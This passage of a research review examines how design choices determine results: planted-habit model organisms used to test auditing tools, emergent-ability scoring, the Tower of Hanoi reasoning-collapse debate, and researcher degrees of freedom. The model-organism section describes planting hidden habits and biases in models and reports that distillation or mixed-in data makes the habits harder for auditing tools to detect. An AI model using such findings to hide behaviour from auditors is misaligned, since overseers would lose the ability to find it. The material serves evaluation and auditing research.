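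The other six methods planted the habit after post-training. The researchers trained on preference pairs, demonstrations or descriptive documents, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

To match the strength of each habit, the researchers gave the models 435 prompts that should bring it out and counted how often it appeared. They then adjusted the learning rate and the length of training until the versions showed the habit at roughly the same rate. Among the OLMo models, the rates were 23 to 31 per cent for cakes, 9 to 15 per cent for Italian food and 75 to 81 per cent for submarines. They left out the models trained on documents about submarines because an investigator could detect the habit from those models' ordinary answers.

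The submarine models show how much the scores still differed. The researchers calculated the difference in activations on general chat data, much as Minder and colleagues had done, and applied the logit lens at the last layer. The score is the average share of predicted probability that falls on words related to the habit.

| How the OLMo model learned the habit | Military prompts on which it mentions submarines | Logit lens score |
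|---|---|---|
| During normal post-training | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| Preference pairs, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Demonstrations, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The habit is about equally strong in all five models, but the highest score is 20 times the lowest. When the researchers applied the lens to the most readable model without subtracting the original model, its score fell from 0.69 to about 0.00001. Someone auditing a real model may have no clean original to subtract.

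The scores changed little when the researchers retrained the cake models on the same data in two other random orders, so these differences weren't just luck. But the ranking of the methods was mostly different for each habit, and it sometimes changed with the base model. The submarine habit was also generally harder to find at the same strength when the training examples were synthetic.

Planting the habit during normal post-training usually gave low scores. With steering and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words), this method scored lowest or close to lowest for every habit. With the logit lens, Italian food was an exception. This is some evidence that the usual model organisms make the tools look better than they are, since this method is closer to how a real model might pick up a habit. However, it covers only one stage of training,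 in very small models.

The earlier remedy, mixing in unrelated data, was unreliable. It lowered the submarine models' logit lens scores, as the table shows. The researchers also tested activation oracles on eight pairs of OLMo models, with and without the extra data. Adding the data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two pairs, substantially raised it in two and barely changed it in four, even though the researchers used ten times the proportion of unrelated data that had been enough for Minder and colleagues.

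The largest fall in scores came from distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's answers. Gemma models learned from OLMo models and vice versa, until the student showed the habit about as often as its teacher. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models but 16.3 per cent in students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model, and that a student doesn't pick this up because it sees the habit only in its teacher's ordinary answers.

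The matching may have missed differences between the planted habits that a single rate doesn't capture. The team already suspected that its training methods caused such differences when it wrote *The model organism lottery*, a post about the first version of the study, which had 54 models and no distillation. The later results fit this. Oracles were right 28.9 per cent of the time for students whose teachers had learned from demonstrations, but only 5.6 per cent for students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs. All the students learned by distillation, so at least part of this gap probably comes from differences in what their teachers wrote.

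### When planting the habit damages the model

Planting a habit can also make a model worse at other tasks. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two cake models from the *Lottery* study that showed the habit about equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other started repeating itself. A test that measures only the habit would score them about the same.

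Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the *Lottery* models and compared their general abilities with their tool scores. Models that had kept more of their general knowledge tended to have higher logit lens scores (a correlation of 0.76), as did models that gave better chat answers (0.61). Logit lens scores also tended to be higher when another language model had more difficulty telling an organism's written reasoning from the original model's (0.58).

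So the more a model resembled its original in these respects, the easier its habit was to read. The constant mark that Minder and colleagues found makes a tool look better than it is, whereas a damaged model may make it look worse. A single organism could have both faults, and nobody could tell from the tool's score how far they cancelled out.

The same link appeared in a second set of model organisms, which had learned to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them using DPO, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most.

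They then planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions. Depending on the bias, the model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or preferred low-intensity medication for Asian patients. These results were mixed. A word-decoding tool revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40).

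Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. A habit that a model learns easily might need less training, which would do less damage to the model, and the habit might also be easier to find. To show that damage itself changes the scores, researchers would have to damage models by different amounts while keeping the habit and the training method fixed.

They recommend DPO over training directly on example answers, because it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also recommend moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back:

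merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about equally strong and brought the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning back towards those of the original model. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to use.

### Where the advice conflicts

All three studies found that models with the same outward habit can differ internally in ways that change a tool's score. A score therefore depends on both the tool and how the model organisms were made, and it may not hold for organisms made another way. The studies disagree most about mixing in other data.

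| Study | Main problem | On mixing in other data | Other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Narrow training leaves an obvious mark | Use as much as the habit allows | Develop more realistic organisms |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Scores depend on how the habit was planted | Don't assume it makes the test harder | Use many training methods, match the habit's strength, include distilled models |
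| Wang and colleagues | Training damages the model | Avoid chat data unless there is another need for it | Use DPO and merge back towards the original |

Part of the disagreement may arise because "mixing" refers to different treatments. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into invented documents, while Wang and colleagues mixed in chat answers, whose style their models picked up. With one chat dataset, bullet-point lists appeared in 11.1 per cent of the models' written reasoning, against 1.5 per cent for the original model. Their medical models also had almost no readable mark before mixing, so mixing could only make that measure worse.

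De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that it also matters who wrote the added text. They had either GPT-4.1 or the model they were going to train rewrite the same training answers. The model kept more of its accuracy on a science test after training on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's, but it learned the planted trait less strongly.

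With a larger model, De la Fuente and Conmy mixed in ordinary instructions that the model had answered itself. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the trained behaviour. When another company's model answered the same instructions, the accuracy did not recover. De la Fuente and Conmy measured abilities and behaviour, not tool scores, so their results don't show whether a model's own answers would also hide the mark.

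Their finding also suggests another explanation for the drop from 41.1 to 16.3 per cent in the *Lottery* study. Its students learned from a different model's answers, the kind of training that did damage here. If damage also lowers oracle scores, some of the drop may be due to weaker students rather than better-hidden habits. Szablewski and colleagues checked that the students wrote coherently, but a model can still write coherently after losing much of its knowledge. Testing the students' general abilities would help to settle this.

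The studies also differ on what makes an organism realistic. Szablewski and colleagues value distilled models because they are cheap to make and hard to read, which makes them useful for finding a tool's limits. But an organism isn't realistic just because tools fail on it. A benchmark made up of only the hardest organisms would build in a pessimistic result, just as narrow fine-tuning can build in an optimistic one. Wang and colleagues judge realism by closeness to the original model. This is more principled, but a model that developed a bad habit naturally might also differ from its predecessor in unexpected ways.

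None of these studies compares a planted habit with the same habit arising naturally. To make that comparison, researchers would need a habit that appeared in ordinary training and that they had confirmed without the tools under test. They could then plant it in an earlier version of the model at the same strength and compare the tools' scores on the two models. The chat-training comparison by Minder and colleagues is the nearest substitute, but chat training changes many things at once, whereas a natural bad habit might be narrow and strong.

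## Scores and puzzles that produce a jump or a collapse

The auditing tests used models that researchers had altered, but a scoring rule can also produce a result with ordinary models that companies have released. Two well-known claims about language models are that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and that models' reasoning collapses when a puzzle passes a certain size. Both claims relied on all-or-nothing scoring, which gives an answer with one mistake the same zero as nonsense.

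### A jump from an all-or-nothing score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. One example was three-digit addition. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, versions of GPT-3 failed at it until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Some safety researchers worried that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

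Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered a simpler explanation. (Rylan Schaeffer had also led the sweep of grid-cell networks.) Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the errors are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

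| Probability that each token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five errors but barely changes the all-or-nothing score. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and raises the score from 0.35 to 0.90. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model in the first row gets about one answer in 1,000 right and would most likely score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions.

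Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real errors aren't independent, but GPT-3 behaved roughly as the formula predicts. They tested four sizes of the model on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as the model grew. When they instead counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

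They also looked at BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of its claimed emergent abilities, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those scores. In a better test, they rescored LaMDA on tasks where its performance had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

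Schaeffer and colleagues then created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, in a range of sizes. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they measured the share of images with an error below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear abruptly for some cutoffs. They got a similar jump from transformers that label handwritten characters, by giving credit only when every label in a sequence was right.

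"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" chose the scores in its image experiments to produce a jump, which is fair in an existence proof. The experiments show that a score can turn smooth improvement into a jump. The evidence that this had happened in language models comes from rescoring the outputs of GPT-3 and LaMDA.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defended the 2022 paper, which he co-wrote. He pointed out that the answer to 15 + 23 is 38 and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to report exact accuracy, since users want correct answers. But his argument is compatible with the criticism, because a model can become useful quite suddenly while the skill behind it improves steadily.

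Wei added that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores from small models could predict when exact accuracy would rise, so a jump might still come as a surprise. He also gave examples in which smoother scores did not remove the jump, such as transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve itself bent sharply.

A smooth score can also hide a real change. Suppose a model does no better than chance on questions with four options. If it puts all its probability on one option at random, its Brier score, where lower is better, averages 1.5. If it gives each option 25 per cent, the score is 0.75. A model that only learns to spread its probability evenly therefore appears to make steady progress before it can pick the right answer more often than chance.

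Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that the Brier score improved early in this way on exam questions in English and Chinese. But the probability that their models gave to the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the flat stretch, because a probability gives partial credit. The rise after it was gradual, however, rather than a sudden jump.

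Random variation between training runs complicates both sides' accounts. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did poorly. The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer with a smoothly varying measure, the loss on its worst token.

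As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success was rising gradually. No run succeeded below a certain size, but that size was well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed near zero during training, then jumped between two saved versions of the model. Plotting probability can exaggerate how abrupt the change is, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is almost invisible on the graph but halves the loss.

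They had other evidence that something specific had changed inside the model. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the later version into the earlier one gave the earlier version most of the new ability. In a small artificial task, the loss itself fell in steps, and each step came as the network learned one part of the pattern.

A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic came largely from how it was scored. The abrupt changes during training are real, but they happen at different times in different runs, and larger models tend to learn the same ability earlier, so these changes only weakly support the idea that an ability appears at one particular model size.

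### Puzzles that double in length

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a change in the opposite direction in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer), including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the player has to move the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for fifteen discs.

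In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces swap sides along a line, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

A program played out each list of moves and counted an answer as correct only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position, even if a shorter solution existed. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be reaching "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

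The scoring rule would produce a collapse in Tower of Hanoi even if nothing changed in how a model reasoned. Suppose a model makes independent mistakes at a constant rate:

| Discs | Moves needed | Whole answer right, 1% errors per move | Whole answer right, 0.1% errors per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 127 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.00003 | 0.36 |
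| 15 | 32,767 | 0 | 0 |

Any model that sometimes makes mistakes will fail once a puzzle is large enough, so a collapse alone is weak evidence about reasoning. The puzzle size at which the model fails is more informative because it depends on the model's error rate.

The shorter puzzles are better evidence of a weakness, because the scoring rule can't turn a low error rate into failures on so few moves. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, yet most of the models failed it. To succeed less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 moves, a model has to get fewer than about 76 per cent of its moves right. For Checker Jumping with four pieces of each colour, which takes 24 moves, the threshold is about 88 per cent.

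### River crossings with no solution

The original version of the Apple study included river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that these puzzles have no solution. Every model would score zero on them however well it reasoned, so the scores are not evidence about reasoning. Impossible puzzles can make a good test if "this can't be done" counts as the right answer, but the Apple team's grading program accepted only a working list of moves.

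The revised version of the study leaves these puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues explained that six or more pairs require a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. This explanation understates the problem, since the omitted puzzles had no solution. The researchers also argued that their main finding was unaffected, because most of the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

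This defence is sound for the models they tested, but the failure was not general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, but much more with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs.

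The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle takes hardly any planning with a boat for four. Two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can be repeated until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so no crossing can break the rule about rival agents. The Apple researchers were therefore right that a bigger boat changes the puzzle, but the result still shows that a long answer isn't enough to make a model fail.

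### Output limits and short programs

Lawsen also objected that some answers were too long for the models to write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs, 82,000 for 13 and 330,000 for 15. Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000, so in practice puzzles with 13 or more discs were as impossible for them as the river crossings. The revised study stops at 12 discs.

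The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, where the full answer takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's first version had estimated that models would reach the limit with far fewer discs, because it assumed that they had to repeat their whole list of moves at every step. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected this and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. In a replication posted online, one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

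This might partly explain why the models wrote less on larger puzzles, but not why they made wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Gemini still struggled at around eight discs.

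Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Most succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one wouldn't show that a model understands the puzzle. They have a point, since the program is a standard exercise. But if a model can produce the method on request, its failure to list 32,767 moves can't show that it lacks the method.

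Lawsen also objected to the original prompt's instruction to find the shortest solution in Blocks World. This is much harder than finding just any solution, although the scoring accepted both. The prompt in the revised version calls only for a sequence of moves.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

As a control, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which they took as further evidence that models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

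The control worked better for one puzzle than for the other. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard recursive method, which leads directly to the right moves. For Checker Jumping, it contained a backtracking search, which tries every possible move and goes back when it gets stuck. A model following this method still has to search for the solution, so it is not surprising that the prompt didn't help. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for both puzzles. The prompt gives the winning strategy, and the model has to write down the position after every move, which makes it possible to distinguish choosing a wrong move from losing track of the pieces.

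Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found the same kind of collapse and drew the opposite conclusion. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for finding each move and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle. They labelled the discs in random order so that the models could not reproduce a memorised solution. Accuracy fell sharply as c grew. They argued that, since the rule left nothing to work out, the cause must be small errors that build up.

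They found that a constant, independent error rate, as in the table above, fits the data badly. In their model, small errors in attention accumulate along the text and cause a mistake only when their total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers: r, for the level of noise, and q, for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 1 for 31 moves, 0.46 for 127 and 0.14 for 255. A constant error rate of 1 per cent gives 0.73, 0.28 and 0.08 for the same numbers of moves. The curve for r = 0.0001 is closer to the Apple team's finding that Claude solved five-disc puzzles almost perfectly but failed with a few more discs.

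A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of collapse, so a good fit to one puzzle would be weak evidence. But Raju and Netrapalli tested eight tasks, and their formula did not always fit. It failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then fit when they made the model follow a fixed method. They suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

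Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so an unlucky choice becomes likely over a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether this caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 again without the randomness, and its accuracy still collapsed. That rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, but not the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arise inside the network before it chooses a token.

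The two groups therefore agree that models can have the right method for Tower of Hanoi available and still fail to carry it out for hundreds of moves. They disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning. The unreliability matters either way to someone who wants a model to do long tasks without tools, but it is poor evidence that the model can't work out what to do.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

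*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again accepted only completely valid solutions. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50 per cent. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these results don't show where the limit is at the end of 2026.

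Utsho and colleagues expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and one that relies on shallow patterns to collapse abruptly. But they also give the formula for a constant error rate in Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A model could use the right method throughout, slip about once in 200 moves, and still show the abrupt drop that they treat as a sign of shallow patterns. The shape of the decline therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

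The position of the first mistake is more useful than an all-or-nothing score. If a model gets 1 per cent of moves wrong however many discs there are, its first mistake will always come after about 100 moves on average. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain why the first mistake came earlier in the larger puzzle. The model may have lost track of the method, or it may have made mistakes more often because it wrote less reasoning. Giving it the method and making it record every position, at both sizes, would help to show which.

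## What the cases share and where they differ

All-or-nothing scoring is a way of marking answers, and a centre-surround training target is a detail of how a simulated animal was trained, but each largely determined the result of an experiment about something else. The table compares the seven cases, from grid cells to puzzle scores.

| Case | Choice that fixed the result | Derivable beforehand? | Disclosed? | Who found it, and how | What survived |
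|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | Centre-surround training target | Mostly, by Fourier analysis | Partly; code and published formula differed | Schaeffer and colleagues, by varying the target | Path integration lines up the lattices |
| Superposition | Rare features and a ReLU at the output | Yes, in a few lines | Yes | The original researchers, by algebra and by removing the ReLU | Proof that networks can pack features; unexpected shapes |
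| Compressed computation | Residual connection through random directions | Yes, but nobody did it | Yes, but not its effect | Bhagat and colleagues, by removing the mixing | A testbed, after a change of loss |
| In-context learning | Linear attention, with each input joined to its answer | Yes, for one layer | Yes | Mahankali and colleagues, by proof | Proof that attention can perform gradient descent |
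| Supplied goals | Goal placed in the training or the prompt | Its presence, but not its persistence or strength | Yes | Several groups, by changing instructions and conditions | Evidence of what models can do, and when |
| Planted habits | Narrow training data | Only roughly | Yes, but not its effect | Minder and colleagues, by reading activations on unrelated text | Known answers for comparing tools |
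| Jumps and collapses | All-or-nothing scoring | Yes, from the error rate | Yes | Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, by rescoring the same answers | Some abrupt changes in training; failures on short puzzles |

In most of these cases the researchers disclosed the design choice but didn't always explain its effect, often because they didn't know it. For example, Braun and colleagues fully described their network's wiring in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* but misjudged what it would do. A complete methods section can therefore still leave readers with the wrong explanation.

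Whether a result was derivable also depends on when one asks. The proof that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step came a year after the experiment. Finding the result obvious after reading the proof doesn't show that the experimenters should have expected it. The result is still weak evidence about language models, because the strength of the evidence depends on what the design allowed, not on what anyone knew at the time.

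### Four ways to build in a result

Some of these results follow from the design by algebra. Under the assumptions of the superposition model, one can calculate when two features will share a dimension, and the result for linear attention is similar. Rerunning such an experiment doesn't test the result, because the same algebra applies to every run. It is more useful to solve the smallest version on paper first, then look for results the calculation doesn't give. In the superposition study, these included the particular shapes the features formed. The calculation can also be incomplete. For example, the theory of grid cells predicted lattices for many targets that almost never produced them.

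Other results depend on a search through settings. Braun and colleagues chose the width of the compressed-computation network this way. The final design may look reasonable and doesn't show the search, so a reader has to ask how many settings the researchers tried and why they stopped. It also helps to ask whether they could have found the effect without knowing what to look for. Schaeffer and colleagues think it "highly improbable" that networks trained to path integrate would have predicted grid cells if neuroscientists had not already discovered them.

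Scoring is the easiest source to check, because researchers can apply a different measure to answers they already have, without training anything again. If the jump disappears, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic, the scoring rule produced it. Otherwise, the cause lies in the model, the task or the training.

An unnoticed detail is much harder to find because nobody knows where to look. One way to find it is to remove parts of the system one at a time. Another is to rebuild the system from its published description, which can expose a mismatch like the one between the grid-cell formula and the code. These checks are needed even when the system scores well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from the compressed-computation dispute that researchers who compare a network's loss with a baseline also need to check the mechanism.

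These sources often occur together. The compressed-computation result involved both an unnoticed detail and a search, and once Bhagat and colleagues identified the detail, its effect followed from algebra. An experiment that passes one check therefore still needs the others.

A result that follows from the design can still be useful. For an existence proof, a derivation is often better than running the experiment, because it covers a range of settings at once. Predictability also makes a testbed better, as it did for the compressed-computation network when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose a loss that made the outcome more predictable.

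### Researcher degrees of freedom

The best-known study of how a search can produce a result is *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). In it, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard the instrumental. The p-value was 0.040, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur only 4 per cent of the time if the song had no effect. This was below the usual threshold of 5 per cent, so the result counted as evidence that the song had made people younger.

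The data were real and the report was truthful, but it left out the choices that led to the result. Researchers decide what to measure, when to stop collecting data, what to adjust for and which groups to compare. Simmons and colleagues called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. To measure the effect of these choices, they simulated 15,000 samples in which no group truly differed from any other, so every significant result was a false positive.

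| Choice left open | False positives at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|
| Use either of two measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no result | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three groups, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single choice raises the error rate above 13 per cent, but together they raise it to about 61 per cent. A simpler calculation shows why errors build up so fast. If each of k independent tries has a 5 per cent chance of a false success, then

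chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

For 20 tries, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.36, or about 64 per cent. The four choices therefore raised that chance about as much as 18 independent tries would. They allow 72 analyses (3 × 2 × 3 × 4) if every option can go with every other, but the analyses overlap because they use much of the same data.

Researchers can have this problem even if they run only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. A researcher who looks at the data and then tests whichever sex shows the larger difference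 can honestly report running one test, but the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 per cent.

Gelman and Loken came to regret the spread of the term "researcher degrees of freedom" because it suggests that people knowingly try one analysis after another. They think researchers more often make a sensible choice in response to the data, without noticing that different data would have led them to a different sensible choice.

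The same thing can happen across a whole field. The first path-integrating networks, in 2018, produced square or irregular grids. Sorscher and colleagues then changed the target and got hexagons. They had a mathematical reason for the change and may have tried few alternatives, but they would have had much less reason to change the target if the earlier networks had produced clean hexagons.

### Writing the world as well as the test

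In a toy experiment, the researcher designs the world under study as well as the analysis. Psychologists, by comparison, can choose how to analyse people's answers but not how human minds work. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how much difference this makes. They invented a statistical prediction method called AINET, a variation on the elastic net, an established method, and expected it to be no better than the original. In a simulation they had planned and registered in advance, the two performed almost identically.

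They then set out to make AINET look good. They changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear, and AINET then beat logistic regression, another standard method, under some conditions. It still had little or no advantage over the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the conditions with little data per variable. They could justify each step, for example by saying they had designed AINET for small datasets.

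The first step differs from the errors in the Beatles study. The song did not make anyone younger, and a larger study would probably have shown this. But AINET really does beat logistic regression under the altered conditions, and a larger simulation would only confirm it. The researchers chose those conditions because AINET wins under them. Statistical tests can't catch this problem, because they check whether chance could explain the result within the simulated world, not whether that world resembles the real one.

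The changes needn't be large. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) describe a standard test for methods that estimate treatment effects. The test combines real information about people with invented outcomes. When Alicia Curth and colleagues changed only the formula for the outcomes, the ranking of the methods changed substantially. A simulated world also contains only what its designers know how to model, so it always leaves out factors they haven't thought of.

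The problem is worse because simulations are easy to repeat. Pawel and colleagues note that researchers can often rerun a simulation under new conditions at practically no extra cost, whereas a psychologist has to recruit more people. If an effect appears in only one run in 1,000, a researcher who makes 1,000 independent runs still has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks for a single paper, and their search was informative because they reported the failures.

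Failed designs seldom appear in print. Positive results are easier to publish in this kind of research too, according to Pawel and colleagues. Suppose 20 groups each try one design with a 5 per cent chance of a false success, and only those that succeed write a paper. The chance that at least one misleading paper appears is again 64 per cent, although no group tried more than once. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many groups tried.

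The designers also usually have a stake in the result. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) observe that people who propose a new statistical method often create the simulated data used to test it. They quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who thought it "very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison" and easy to cheat by accident. One way to cheat by accident is to put more work into tuning the new method than the old one. Researchers who build a toy network to demonstrate an idea are in much the same position.

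### Finding out which choices matter

The obvious defence is that every model simplifies, which means choosing what to leave out. If making such choices discredited a toy experiment, no toy experiment could be evidence of anything. Poinsot and colleagues add that researchers often need an artificial world because it is the only kind in which they know the truth. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, for example, but a simulation can supply both outcomes. In their view, a bias in the design isn't necessarily harmful if researchers know about it and state where the results apply.

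This defence is right about choices in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular choice produced a particular result. Researchers usually find that out through robustness analysis, in which they change parts of a model and see which results remain. The biologist Richard Levins argued for this method in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" when several models with different simplifications lead to similar results.

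In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) distinguish three versions of the method by what the modeller changes. In Schelling's model of segregation, the modeller could change a number (such as the size of the board), change an assumption (such as the rule for moving), or replace the board with a different kind of model.

A favourite example is the Volterra principle, which concerns predators and their prey. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators, with

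growth of prey = rV − aVP

growth of predators = bVP − mP

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply when left alone, m is the rate at which predators die without food, and a and b describe the effects of hunting. The populations are in balance when the number of predators is P = r/a and the number of prey is V = m/b. A pesticide that kills both species at rate k lowers r by k and raises m by k, so the balance moves to P = (r − k)/a and V = (m + k)/b. There are then fewer predators and, surprisingly, more prey.

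The equations leave out much, including any limit on the prey's food. But Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same effect in simulations that follow individual animals, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the form of the equations. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Weisberg had argued that such a result gains some support even without direct evidence, once modellers have identified the structure that produces it.

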